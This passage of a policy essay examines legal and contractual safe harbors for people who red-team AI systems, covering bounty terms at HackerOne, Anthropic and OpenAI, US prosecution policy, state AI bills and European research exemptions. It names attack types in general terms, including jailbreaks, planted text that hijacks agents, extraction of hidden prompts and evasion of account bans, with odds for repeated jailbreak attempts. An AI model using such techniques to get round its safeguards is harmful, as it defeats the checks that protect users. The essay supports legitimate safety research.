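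An outside standard would at least make the result easier to predict. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests basing safe harbors on best practices from a new body for AI, modeled on the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of American public companies. A researcher could then check her plan against the published practices before starting. The paper also recommends that safe harbors protect researchers from account bans as well as lawsuits, and notes that companies could promise both without waiting for legislation.

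For accounts, Longpre and colleagues propose that universities, government bodies or nonprofits, rather than the company, approve researchers and give them access through the institution's own keys. Meta set a precedent by letting outside academics study its social media data with the University of Michigan as the intermediary. Under the AI proposal, though, each institution would be responsible for any misuse of its keys, so a cautious university would have good reason to approve only people it knew well.

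Their alternative relies on appeals. A researcher registers beforehand, giving her affiliation, the sensitive topics she plans to test and a timetable. If the company's systems flag her account, its staff check three things:

- whether she belongs to a recognized research institution
- whether what she did matches her plan
- whether she has broken the disclosure rules, for example by publishing early

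Even if she passes all three checks, a company that still has concerns can suspend her and contact her supervisor. She can then appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and get a decision in perhaps 30 days.

Thirty days is a long time to lose access to a hosted model that may change in the meantime. A call to a graduate student's department head could also frighten her more than the suspension did. The company may suspend anyone who hasn't registered, so a hobbyist without an institution would gain little.

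### Flaws that many models share

A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel summarize a plan that they and 32 co-authors published in March 2025 for coordinating reports of such flaws. They say many researchers either report nothing or tell only one developer.

One proposal is a standard flaw report that names the system, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and lists the policies the flaw violates. Because a model can answer the same question differently each time, the report should also give the rate at which the bad answer appears. A company can check a claim of three harmful answers in 100 attempts, whereas a single screenshot might show a fluke.

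Developers would accept these reports through a dedicated program rather than a general email address. The program would cover safety and trustworthiness as well as security, and people could report anonymously and still answer the company's questions. Its safe harbor would also shift the burden of proof, with the company promising not to take legal action unless there was evidence that a researcher had broken the rules.

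Anonymous reporting is hard to combine with protection for accounts. A company can't protect a researcher's account if it doesn't know which one is hers, so she would have to choose between staying anonymous and relying on the company's promise to protect her account.

The plan's most ambitious part is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass each report of a flaw to everyone affected, from model developers to the makers of apps built on their models. It would set a period of secrecy for sensitive flaws and eventually inform the public. A tester could then report a shared flaw without testing every rival's model herself, which those models' terms may forbid. The center would need excellent security because it would hold details of unfixed flaws that affect many systems.

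A coordination center would also need companies to change their rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, asks researchers to report separately to each affected organization and promises never to restrict reports about similar flaws elsewhere. But it tells them not to reveal any details of a flaw in Anthropic's systems to a third party until Anthropic gives written notice. Read literally, that restriction covers reports to a coordination center.

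People from 24 organizations, including Google, Microsoft, HackerOne and Bugcrowd, helped write the plan. Their participation shows interest inside those companies but doesn't commit the companies to the plan. Seven months later, Google's AI bounty excluded jailbreaks.

### HackerOne's AI statement, clause by clause

On January 20, HackerOne (2026) announced a standard safe harbor for AI testing that any of its customers can adopt. Ilona Cohen, its chief legal and policy officer, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the industry had to act without further guidance from the Justice Department.

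The definition in HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* covers accessing or using an AI system to look for a "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome". HackerOne's older statement for software covers accessing a computer "solely" to test for a security flaw. The AI statement drops "solely", which should reassure a researcher who also wants to publish a paper.

The new wording still has gaps. If a company deliberately trained a shopping assistant to favor its own brand, it could argue that the bias was neither a flaw nor unintended. The wording also requires that the research mainly benefit the AI system or "those who use" it. When an employer screens applicants with a chatbot, the employer is arguably the user, so research that mainly helps the applicants might not qualify. "Those whom it affects" would be better.

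**Authorization.** The company declares good-faith AI research "authorized activity". Like Meta's bounty terms, this goes further than a promise not to sue.

The safe harbor covers research on systems the company owns or controls, if the tester reports it while the program is active. A tester who publishes without telling the company gets no protection. A tester who starts while the program is open but finishes after it closes may also be unprotected, even though HackerOne advises companies never to remove protection retroactively.

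The company waives the terms of service that would interfere with the research, "on a limited basis". The waiver deals with the contradiction Elazari found in software bounties, which invited testers to do things the ordinary terms forbade.

**Legal action.** The company won't sue the researcher or report her to the authorities, even for bypassing its technical protections. Longpre and colleagues' draft doesn't include a promise not to report researchers. Such a promise could matter a great deal, since prosecutors often learn about a computer crime from the victim.

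If someone other than the company sues the researcher, the company will make it known that the research was in good faith, provided she asks and the company has the information. It doesn't offer to pay for her defense.

Examples of bad faith include demanding money for findings, doing unnecessary damage, taking sensitive data and copying the system to build a competitor. The statement doesn't name anyone to settle borderline cases. It tells researchers to ask the company first.

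The statement contains no promise to keep accounts open. A researcher could argue that the company has waived the rule she broke, but an automated system may close her account before any employee looks at it. The statement also doesn't mention when she may publish.

Unlike HackerOne's safe harbor statement for software, its statement for AI testing applies only if a customer opts in. Customers who opt in must ask HackerOne's staff to switch it off, and a badge on the program's page shows testers that it applies. HackerOne named no adopters in its announcement. The announcement listed Anthropic as a customer, but the AI safe harbor field is blank in HackerOne's record of Anthropic's bounty policy of May 7, 2026.

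### What Anthropic and OpenAI promise

Anthropic wrote its own safe harbor for that bounty. It won't take legal action over research that it judges, in its "sole determination", to be a good-faith effort to find and disclose flaws under the policy. It generally presumes good faith if the tester follows a list of rules. But the policy doesn't describe the research as authorized, so it offers less protection than HackerOne's statement or Meta's bounty terms.

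One of Anthropic's rules requires testers to comply with all applicable laws. This is circular for the reason Elazari identified, since whether testers have complied with the CFAA depends partly on whether Anthropic authorized them.

Anthropic's bounty excludes jailbreaks and harmful output, but the company asks people to email it about jailbreaks with enough detail to reproduce them. Its usage policy forbids jailbreaking without prior authorization. A volunteer who sends such an email therefore gives Anthropic a detailed account of how she broke its rules, and the bounty's safe harbor doesn't clearly cover her. Anthropic may never have punished anyone for such an email, but a nervous researcher can't be sure of that.

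Anthropic already has most of what it would need to protect bounty participants' accounts. Participants must open their test accounts with a HackerOne email address and label their requests with their HackerOne username, so the company can tell their traffic from everyone else's. But Anthropic doesn't promise in its policy to leave those accounts open.

In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a bounty for safety problems that don't count as conventional security flaws. It covers planted text that hijacks another person's agent, leaks of proprietary information about a model's reasoning, and ways to evade account bans. To qualify, a hijacking must work at least half the time, which filters out flukes but also excludes attacks that could do a lot of harm. If planted text hijacked one agent in ten and 10,000 agents read it, the attacker would control about 1,000 agents.

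Jailbreaks are out of scope unless they lead directly to user harm that OpenAI can take specific steps to fix, and even then OpenAI decides case by case. For example, it won't reward jailbreaks that produce rude language or information anyone could find with a search engine.

| Document | Promises not to sue | Protects accounts | Covers harmful output | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues' draft, March 2024 | Yes, and authorizes the testing | Yes, with reasonable efforts | Yes | After an agreed period, usually 90 days |
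| HackerOne's AI statement, January 2026 | Yes, and authorizes the testing | No | Yes, if it is a flaw or unintended | Not mentioned |
| Anthropic's disclosure policy, February 2025 | Yes, if Anthropic finds good faith | No | No | After written notice from Anthropic |
| Anthropic's bounty, May 2026 | Yes, if Anthropic finds good faith | No | No | After written confirmation from Anthropic |
| OpenAI's safety bounty announcement, March 2026 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Rarely | Not mentioned |

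OpenAI's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy*, dated November 20, 2025, doesn't mention lawsuits, and it refers testers to the bounty's detailed rules. Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish and only wants to coordinate the timing. But neither of its policies sets a deadline for Anthropic to reply, so a researcher who follows them could wait indefinitely.

Both companies pay for some jailbreaks, on narrower terms. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of a system meant to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI runs a bounty for biological risks, most recently on GPT-5.6. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience. Those OpenAI accepts have permission to jailbreak the model, but they must sign a non-disclosure agreement that limits what they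 can write about it.

OpenAI's public bounty covers some of the tests that carry the most legal risk under the CFAA, such as extracting hidden information or hijacking agents. It mostly excludes attempts to get forbidden answers, for which testers have a better defense under the statute. The testers it excludes therefore need a waiver of OpenAI's terms and a promise not to close their accounts more than they need protection from a CFAA claim.

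### Could attackers use the same protection?

Longpre and colleagues say that anyone who exploits a flaw or breaks the rules forfeits the protection. This is their answer to the objection that a criminal could claim to be a researcher and demand the same treatment.

The reporting requirement mostly works in lawsuits, but it works less well when a company catches someone early. A person who has a working jailbreak but hasn't yet used it for anything can say that they were going to report it. The draft safe harbors require "prompt" reporting without defining it. A fixed deadline, such as seven days after the first success, would make this excuse easier to check, because the company could find the date of that success in its logs.

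Promising not to close accounts is harder, because a ban limits how many times someone can try. Suppose each attempt to jailbreak a model has a 1% chance of working. An attacker who loses the account after ten attempts has about a 10% chance of success, while one who gets 100 attempts has about a 63% chance. The promise could therefore help an attacker even if the company later withdrew it, though someone who can easily open new accounts would gain much less.

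A company can reduce this risk by keeping its filters on for protected accounts. The researcher then sees what an ordinary customer sees, which is usually what she wants to test, and an attacker gets no special access. The company can also exclude weapons and similar subjects from the open promise and handle them by application, as OpenAI does for biology. Testing a hiring chatbot for bias also takes many attempts, but a malicious person gains very little from making them.

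### A flaw in a shop's chatbot

Each of these promises comes from a single company, but AI products often involve several. Suppose an online shop runs its customer service chatbot on an AI developer's model. A researcher discovers that text in a product review can make the chatbot reveal another customer's order. The shop wrote the chatbot's instructions and connected it to the orders, while the model runs on the developer's servers.

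If the shop has adopted HackerOne's AI statement, it can't sue her over good-faith testing that she reports. But the statement says that it can't authorize research on third parties' AI systems and doesn't bind those third parties. The developer is a third party, and her messages went through its computers as well as the shop's.

The developer's own policy may not cover her either. Anthropic's applies only to systems that Anthropic owns, operates or controls. Google says its main bounty covers web services that belong to Google or another Alphabet company. OpenAI requires anyone testing agents that use MCP, a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data, to follow the terms of any third party involved. If this chatbot used MCP to reach the orders and the shop's terms banned testing, her test would also break OpenAI's rules.

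She probably has no contract with the developer, since she used the chatbot through the shop. That makes it harder for the developer to sue her for breaking its terms. It also means she has no account there for a technical safe harbor to protect. The developer might suspend the shop instead, because the suspicious requests came from the shop's account.

The table assumes that each promise covers this test.

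| Who has made a promise | Could the shop sue? | Could the developer sue? | Could a prosecutor charge her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The shop | No | Yes | Yes, but the shop's permission helps her |
| The developer | Yes | No | Yes, but the developer's permission helps her |
| Both | No | No | Yes, but with a much weaker case |

One promise may be enough to change her decision. In the earlier example, the researcher faced a 5% chance that someone would pursue her, and her expected cost was $5,000 against a gain of $4,000. Suppose the shop accounts for 3 percentage points of that risk, the developer for 1.5 and a prosecutor for 0.5. The shop's promise cuts the risk to 2% and her expected cost to $2,000, so she goes ahead. If only the developer made a promise, her expected cost would be $3,500, just below her gain.

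The customer whose order the researcher saw hasn't promised anything and might complain to the police. HackerOne suggests that a clear authorization may help a company show, under some privacy laws, that such access wasn't a data breach it has to report. This gives the shop its own reason to adopt the statement. The researcher could avoid most of the problem by testing only with orders she placed herself.

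A company can't promise that prosecutors won't bring charges. The Justice Department's policy probably covers this researcher, because leaking another customer's order is clearly a security flaw, but it doesn't bind state prosecutors. Some tests can be illegal even with everyone's permission. Longpre and colleagues note that knowingly getting a model to generate certain kinds of content, especially images and video, can be a crime in some places whatever the tester's purpose. They recommend that governments issue clear guidance for such tests and, where appropriate, create safe harbors that may require legislation.

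## Whether a statute can protect good faith without protecting attackers

Only a government can promise not to prosecute a tester, even if a company has promised not to sue her. That promise requires a definition of good faith that a court can apply to someone it knows nothing about. Congress wrote its first attempts at such a definition into Section 1201 itself in 1998.

### Two disputes in 2001

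One of those early exceptions allows security testing, but only if the computer's owner authorizes it. Another allows encryption research if the researcher first makes a good-faith effort to get permission. To decide whether the researcher qualifies, a court must consider whether she studies, works or has training in the field, and whether she told the copyright owner what she found. So Congress defined good faith partly by credentials, which an amateur may not have.

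The exceptions didn't prevent two famous disputes in 2001. In September 2000, a music industry group had invited the public to break the digital watermarks it planned to put in recordings. A team led by Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, entered but gave up its claim to the prize because winners had to sign a confidentiality agreement. When the researchers prepared to publish, the Recording Industry Association of America warned them in a letter that they could face action under the copyright act. They withdrew the paper from a workshop and asked a court to rule that they could publish. The association then said it had never meant to sue, and the team presented the paper that August. In November the judge dismissed the case because there was no longer a live dispute, so other researchers learned nothing from it about what the law allowed.

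Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer, fared worse. He worked for ElcomSoft, which sold a program that removed restrictions from Adobe's e-books. FBI agents arrested him in July 2001 after he gave a talk in Las Vegas on e-book security. Adobe had complained to the authorities, but a week after the arrest, facing protests, it called for his release. Prosecutors continued the case, then dropped the charges against him that December in return for his testimony. A jury acquitted ElcomSoft a year later.

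The charges concerned the program rather than the talk. Park and Albert note that criminal cases under Section 1201 have generally targeted commercial sellers of such tools. Still, Sklyarov spent about three weeks in jail, and the company that started the case couldn't stop it.

### The security research exemption since 2015

The Librarian of Congress first exempted good-faith security research in general from Section 1201 in 2015, with tight limits. *Section 1201 Security Research Exemption*, by TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, describes how those limits loosened. TLPC represented Felten and another computer scientist, Alex Halderman, in the 2018 round.

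| Limit | 2015 | 2018 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she may test | Mainly consumer devices, land vehicles and some medical implants | Any computer program | Any computer program |
| Where | A "controlled" environment designed to avoid harm | An environment designed to avoid harm | No change |
| Other laws | She must break none of them, including the CFAA | No change | A reminder that other laws may still apply |

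The first limit had kept researchers away from systems such as voting machines, avionics and traffic control infrastructure. The second seemed to confine them to a laboratory, though some flaws appear only in the field.

The condition about other laws did the most to spread legal doubt from one statute to another. If a lawyer saw a 30% chance that a test violated the CFAA, the exemption from Section 1201 had at least a 30% chance of failing too. The clinic argued that no researcher could know every state and federal law that might apply. The acting Register of Copyrights was unconvinced in 2018, but three years later the Copyright Office removed the condition, using language that Rapid7 (2021) had proposed. Rapid7 sells security products and had an interest in the outcome, but the Justice Department and the NTIA also supported wider protection.

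The exemption still requires that the researcher lawfully acquired the device or has permission from whoever runs the system. Someone testing a downloaded model on her own laptop can meet that condition, but someone testing a hosted chatbot without permission can't. In 2024 the Copyright Office refused a separate exemption for AI research. The existing exemption also lifts only the ban on circumvention, not the separate ban on distributing circumvention tools, so it wouldn't have helped ElcomSoft.

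Supporters of the security research exemption must also ask for it again every three years. The Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* lists it among the existing exemptions, and the Register intends to recommend renewing it in 2027, so the exemption as amended in 2021 looks fairly secure for now. But researchers told Pisaniello and colleagues that the exemption doesn't always settle their fears.

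### What the Justice Department promised in 2022

The Justice Department reused the Copyright Office's definition when it rewrote its policy on CFAA charges in May 2022. Under *9-48.000*, the relevant part of the department's manual for prosecutors, they should decline a case if the evidence shows good-faith security research. Such research means accessing a computer "solely" to test, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability. The researcher must work in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public, and must use what she learns "primarily to promote the security or safety" of that type of device or service, or of its users.

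A lesser-known part of the same policy probably does more to protect people who test chatbots, because it applies regardless of motive. Prosecutors may not charge someone with exceeding authorized access solely for breaking the terms of a web service that is open to the public. This includes services that let people register, free or paid, "without human intervention". A chatbot account opened with an email address and a credit card fits that description. A tester who checks a chatbot for hiring bias falls outside the policy's definition of security research, but her breach of the terms alone still isn't enough for a federal charge.

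Prosecutors must show that code or configuration divided the computer into areas, that the defendant entered one she had no right to enter under any conditions, and that she knew the facts that made her access unauthorized. Another customer's files would easily count as an off-limits area, and a hidden system prompt might, but a rude answer from a chatbot is hard to describe as one. The barrier needn't have worked, because prosecutors can use even a failed technical measure as evidence that the defendant knew she was unwelcome, and they could try to use a model's refusals the same way.

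Suppose a company tells a researcher clearly in writing to stop, and she receives and understands the letter. From then on, the Department treats her as unauthorized, and she has to rely on the definition of good-faith research.

That definition is the last of eight factors that prosecutors weigh. Another is the need for deterrence, which may be greater under the policy when the conduct belongs to a new area of crime or uses a "novel or sophisticated technique". Good AI security research often uses novel techniques. The instruction to decline good-faith cases is firmer than the other factors, but it applies only if the "available evidence" shows what the researcher did and intended, so a researcher who keeps no notes takes a risk.

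Local prosecutors must also consult the Department's computer crime section before charging anyone under the CFAA. If that section recommends against a charge of exceeding authorized access, prosecutors need approval from the deputy attorney general's office to bring it. A careless prosecutor in one district is therefore unlikely to charge a researcher because of a misunderstanding about how chatbots work.

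The Justice Department's 2022 policy does not bind future administrations. It replaced a 2014 policy and took effect the day it was announced, and another attorney general could replace it just as quickly. Under its last paragraph, it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. Federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges, so a researcher who tests a system in December 2026 is relying on whoever runs the Department until the end of 2031 to keep the policy.

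The DOJ's charging policy also doesn't prevent private lawsuits, as Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* and EFF's *DOJ's New CFAA Policy is a Good Start* (2022) both point out. EFF adds that some state hacking laws are even broader than the CFAA, and it wants Congress or the courts to narrow the statute itself. Members of Congress proposed doing so in a 2013 bill that never passed. The bill was named after the programmer Aaron Swartz, who died while facing CFAA charges.

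It is unclear how many prosecutions the Department of Justice's policy prevented. When announcing it, Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco said the Department had "never been interested" in prosecuting good-faith research. If that is right, the policy mostly changed what researchers could expect.

The policy in the manual is still dated May 2022, although HackerOne asked the White House's science office in late 2025 to work with the Department on protecting AI testers.

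### State laws about AI developers

A legislature writing a new AI law could resolve the legal ambiguity for testers in a paragraph. disclose.io's August 2026 review, *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, covers ten bills on advanced AI in seven states and counts four of them as law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. None of the ten contains a safe harbor for good-faith research or creates a new offense for researchers.

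The bills require large developers to plan for catastrophes and report incidents. California's SB 53 also protects certain employees who raise safety concerns, but this protection doesn't cover an outsider who finds the same problem using an ordinary account.

disclose.io worries mainly about researchers who use AI to test other software. A Michigan bill, HB 4668, lists among the risks a developer must manage a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model". It doesn't distinguish a burglar from a consultant whom the owner hired to break in. A developer could respond by refusing more requests that look like hacking, whoever sends them. California's wording is narrower. It concerns a model that acts with "no meaningful human oversight", which leaves out a person directing each step but could still describe an automated scanner on an authorized job.

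Few tests could cause harm on the scale these bills describe. Michigan's threshold is more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. California's is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or the same amount of damage. disclose.io accepts that the bills, read literally, don't concern ordinary research. It argues that developers will restrict the abilities that could lead to such a disaster, but labels this an inference. AI companies were already refusing requests for help that involves those abilities before the bills existed, so it would be hard to tell how many refusals the laws add.

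If disclose.io is right, the result would be adverse selection on a small scale. A filter can't verify that a user has a signed contract, so it blocks both the consultant and the criminal. Both can switch to a downloadable model, but the consultant's client may not allow it.

disclose.io recommends Connecticut's law as a model for other states. It defines a cyberattack as access to a computer "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization" that impairs data or a system. Testing with the owner's permission is therefore not a cyberattack. But the definition doesn't forbid a developer to treat an authorized test as misuse, which is what a safe harbor would do. It also does nothing for a person who tests a hosted chatbot uninvited, because whether she has authorization is exactly what the lawyers would argue about.

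### Conditions in other countries

Several European governments have gone further than the United States by adding conditions for good-faith research to their criminal law, or promising to. These conditions differ in ways that affect how well they exclude attackers.

| Country | Status | Whom she must tell | Deadline | Limits on access | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | In force since February 2023 | The organization and the national cybersecurity center | Short notice within 24 hours, full report within 72 | Only what is necessary and proportionate | No fraudulent intent |
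| Portugal | Enacted December 2025 | The system's owner and the national cybersecurity center | Immediately | Only what is necessary, with some methods banned | No gain beyond normal professional pay |
| Poland | In force since 2017 | Whoever runs the system | Immediately | No damage, and no harm to public or private interests | Not mentioned |
| Britain | Minister promised a defense in December 2025 | Not settled in the promise | Not settled | Unspecified safeguards | Not settled |
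| Germany | Coalition promise | No exemption yet | None | None | None |
| Italy | National policy of 2026 | The policy invites reports | Offers no legal protection | Unauthorized access remains a crime | Offers no legal protection |

An attacker in Belgium who hasn't sent a full report within three days can no longer claim that he was about to send one. But the deadline depends on a researcher knowing when she has discovered something, as she often does with ordinary software. A chatbot may give one harmful answer in 200 attempts, and she could reasonably spend a week finding out whether it was a fluke. A cautious tester should probably send the short notice before doing that analysis.

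She also needs the Belgian center's consent before she publishes. That could be a considerable burden for an academic, but not for an attacker, who wants secrecy anyway.

Portugal's rule on payment is the strictest in the table. It excludes people who find a flaw and then demand payment. It may also worry a freelancer who lives on bug bounties, because it isn't clear that a bounty from a company she has never worked for counts as normal professional pay. The law also bans certain methods, such as phishing and other tricks played on people. Legislators presumably had human victims in mind, but it isn't clear whether the ban also covers AI testers, who often lie to the system they are testing.

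Poland's exemption depends on the outcome as well as the researcher's conduct. A researcher who takes every precaution and still crashes a server could lose it. Under Belgian and Portuguese law, she can work out more of her legal position in advance.

Britain's security minister, Dan Jarvis, said in December 2025 that the government was looking at a defense for researchers under the Computer Misuse Act. CyberUp, a campaign backed by security companies, wants courts to consider a defendant's intent and competence, and whether the work was proportionate and did more good than harm. Competence is a credential test much like the one in the 1998 American exception, and it would suit established security companies better than teenagers.

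In November 2024 Germany's justice ministry published a draft law under which access wouldn't be criminal if someone needed it to find a flaw and meant to report the flaw to a person who could fix it. The governing coalition collapsed that week, and the draft went no further. The next coalition promised legal certainty for security research, but in August 2026 the Gesellschaft für Informatik, Germany's main society of computer scientists, was still urging the government to start. Its *Zeit zu handeln* presents Belgium and Poland as examples to follow.

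The society's report, *Reform des Computerstrafrechts* (Petersen, Dönnebrink and colleagues, 2026), drew on three workshops and several expert interviews held in May and June. It says that German law punishes accessing protected data, whatever the motive, and that for now volunteer researchers afraid of prosecution often report flaws through the federal cybersecurity agency or the Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association, instead of going to the company. Both receive too many reports, and the club depends on volunteers to handle them, so the flaws still reach someone, but more slowly.

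Under its new national policy, Italy asks researchers to report flaws but gives no legal protection to those who found them through unauthorized access, according to Siracusa (2026) in *L'Italia non protegge gli hacker etici*. Penalties can reach twelve years in prison, and a researcher who reports a flaw may be giving the state evidence against herself.

Italy's policy could still be a useful comparison, because Italy invited reports without changing its criminal law at about the time that Portugal changed its own. If reports rose equally in both countries, the invitation or some wider trend was probably responsible. A larger rise in Portugal would suggest that legal protection matters. A count from Portugal alone would be weak evidence, because published software flaws were increasing everywhere. Petersen and colleagues put the worldwide rise at 25% in the first quarter of 2026 compared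 with a year earlier, so a similar rise in a country's reports after a new law would only match the wider trend.

All these laws deal with hacking offenses and flaws in computer systems. Like the American policy, they don't obviously cover a chatbot that treats applicants with foreign names unfairly. An exemption from criminal law also doesn't reopen an account that a company has closed.

### When the law forbids the test itself

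An image model's developer needs to know whether the model can produce sexual images of children. The direct test is to prompt it for one. If the model produces it, the tester has made an illegal image, regardless of her motives or the developer's permission.

This problem was acute in Britain, where the law allows a "legitimate reason" as a defense for possessing such images but treats making them as a separate offense with much narrower exceptions. In November 2025 the government announced an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorize particular organizations to run these tests. It named AI developers and child protection groups such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds abuse images online and gets them removed. The foundation's reports of AI-generated abuse material had risen from 199 to 426 in a year. The government also said it would bring in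 experts to design safeguards for handling the material and protecting the testers' welfare.

Under this state-run system of vetted access, a British tester qualifies only if a minister has approved her organization, whereas a Belgian researcher qualifies through her conduct and doesn't have to identify herself beforehand. The stricter approach makes sense for this material because the output harms people whoever produces it, and anyone caught with a collection would have a strong incentive to say he was testing a model.

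American defendants have tried a similar defense. Larry Matthews, a radio journalist in the Washington area, sent and received abuse images online in the 1990s and said he was researching a story. A federal court refused to let him present that defense, and an appeals court upheld the ruling in 2000. Because his purpose made no difference, the judges didn't have to decide whether he was telling the truth.

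US federal law on child sexual abuse material covers computer-generated images that look real, and it has no general exception for testing AI models. People charged with possession have a defense if they had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police. This suits someone who finds an image by accident better than someone running a systematic test. If a model fails once in every 100 attempts, a tester would need about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Those attempts would produce three illegal images on average, which is more than the defense allows. The defense also applies to possession, so it may not help against a charge of producing the images.

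Developers can check some things indirectly. In 2023, Stanford researchers searched a huge public set of training data for known abuse images by comparing digital fingerprints, without opening the pictures, and a Canadian child protection center confirmed the matches. This method can show that a model was trained on illegal material, but not how well the finished model's safeguards work, which the British amendment was meant to let testers check.

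### Defendants who claim good faith

Prosecutors usually object that every hacker would claim a good-faith exemption. The Justice Department anticipated this in 2022 by saying that research was no "free pass" for people acting in bad faith, such as someone who finds flaws to extort a device's owner.

A jury heard such a claim a month after the announcement. Paige Thompson, a former Amazon engineer, had found wrongly configured cloud accounts belonging to Capital One and other organizations. She downloaded data on more than 100 million people and used some of the victims' servers to mine cryptocurrency. Her lawyers presented her as an ethical hacker. But she had never reported the problem to Capital One, which heard about it from a stranger who had seen her posts, and the mining was hard to explain as research. The jury convicted her of wire fraud and of several offenses under the CFAA. (Park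 and Albert cite an earlier ruling in her case for a different reason, as a warning that a wrongly configured server may be off limits even if it answers anybody.)

Thompson's claim of good faith failed even though no statute precisely defined the term. Under Belgium's rules it would have failed sooner, because she missed the reporting deadline.

In 2012 Henk Krol, a Dutch politician, looked at a clinic's medical records using a password that a patient had overheard, then went to the press about the clinic's poor security. The court agreed that exposing the weakness served the public, but found that he had opened and printed more records than he needed to prove it, and fined him €750. A condition against excessive access should produce roughly this outcome, in which his motive counted in his favor but he was still punished for going further than he needed to.

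The Modern Solution case shows the opposite failure. In January 2024, a German court fined a programmer €3,000 after he found a password stored in readable form inside the company's software and used it to check what it opened. The local court had at first refused to try him, reasoning that such a password protected nothing, but a higher court overruled it. Petersen and colleagues describe his motive as ethical hacking, but this did not affect his guilt because the German offense has no exception for it. The main reason to leave out such an exception is fear of false claims of good faith, and in this case leaving it out led to the conviction of someone who reported what he found.

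An exemption would not change the decision of the attacker in the earlier example, who expected to gain $50,000 and lose $1,500 to the law. He would attack without it, and a false claim of good faith that always worked would save him only the $1,500. The exemption matters more for petty offenders. A seller who faced the same expected loss but expected to make only $1,000 would be deterred, unless he thought a false claim had more than a one in three chance of working. Conditions such as a short deadline and a ban on demanding money should keep his chances well below that.

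Reporting deadlines work less well against an attacker who realizes he may be caught. Someone who has used a flaw for a month and then notices the company investigating could report it that afternoon and claim to have found it that morning. Belgium's 24-hour rule alone can't expose him. The company would have to search its logs for the first use of the flaw and connect it to him, which is difficult if he used several accounts under false names.
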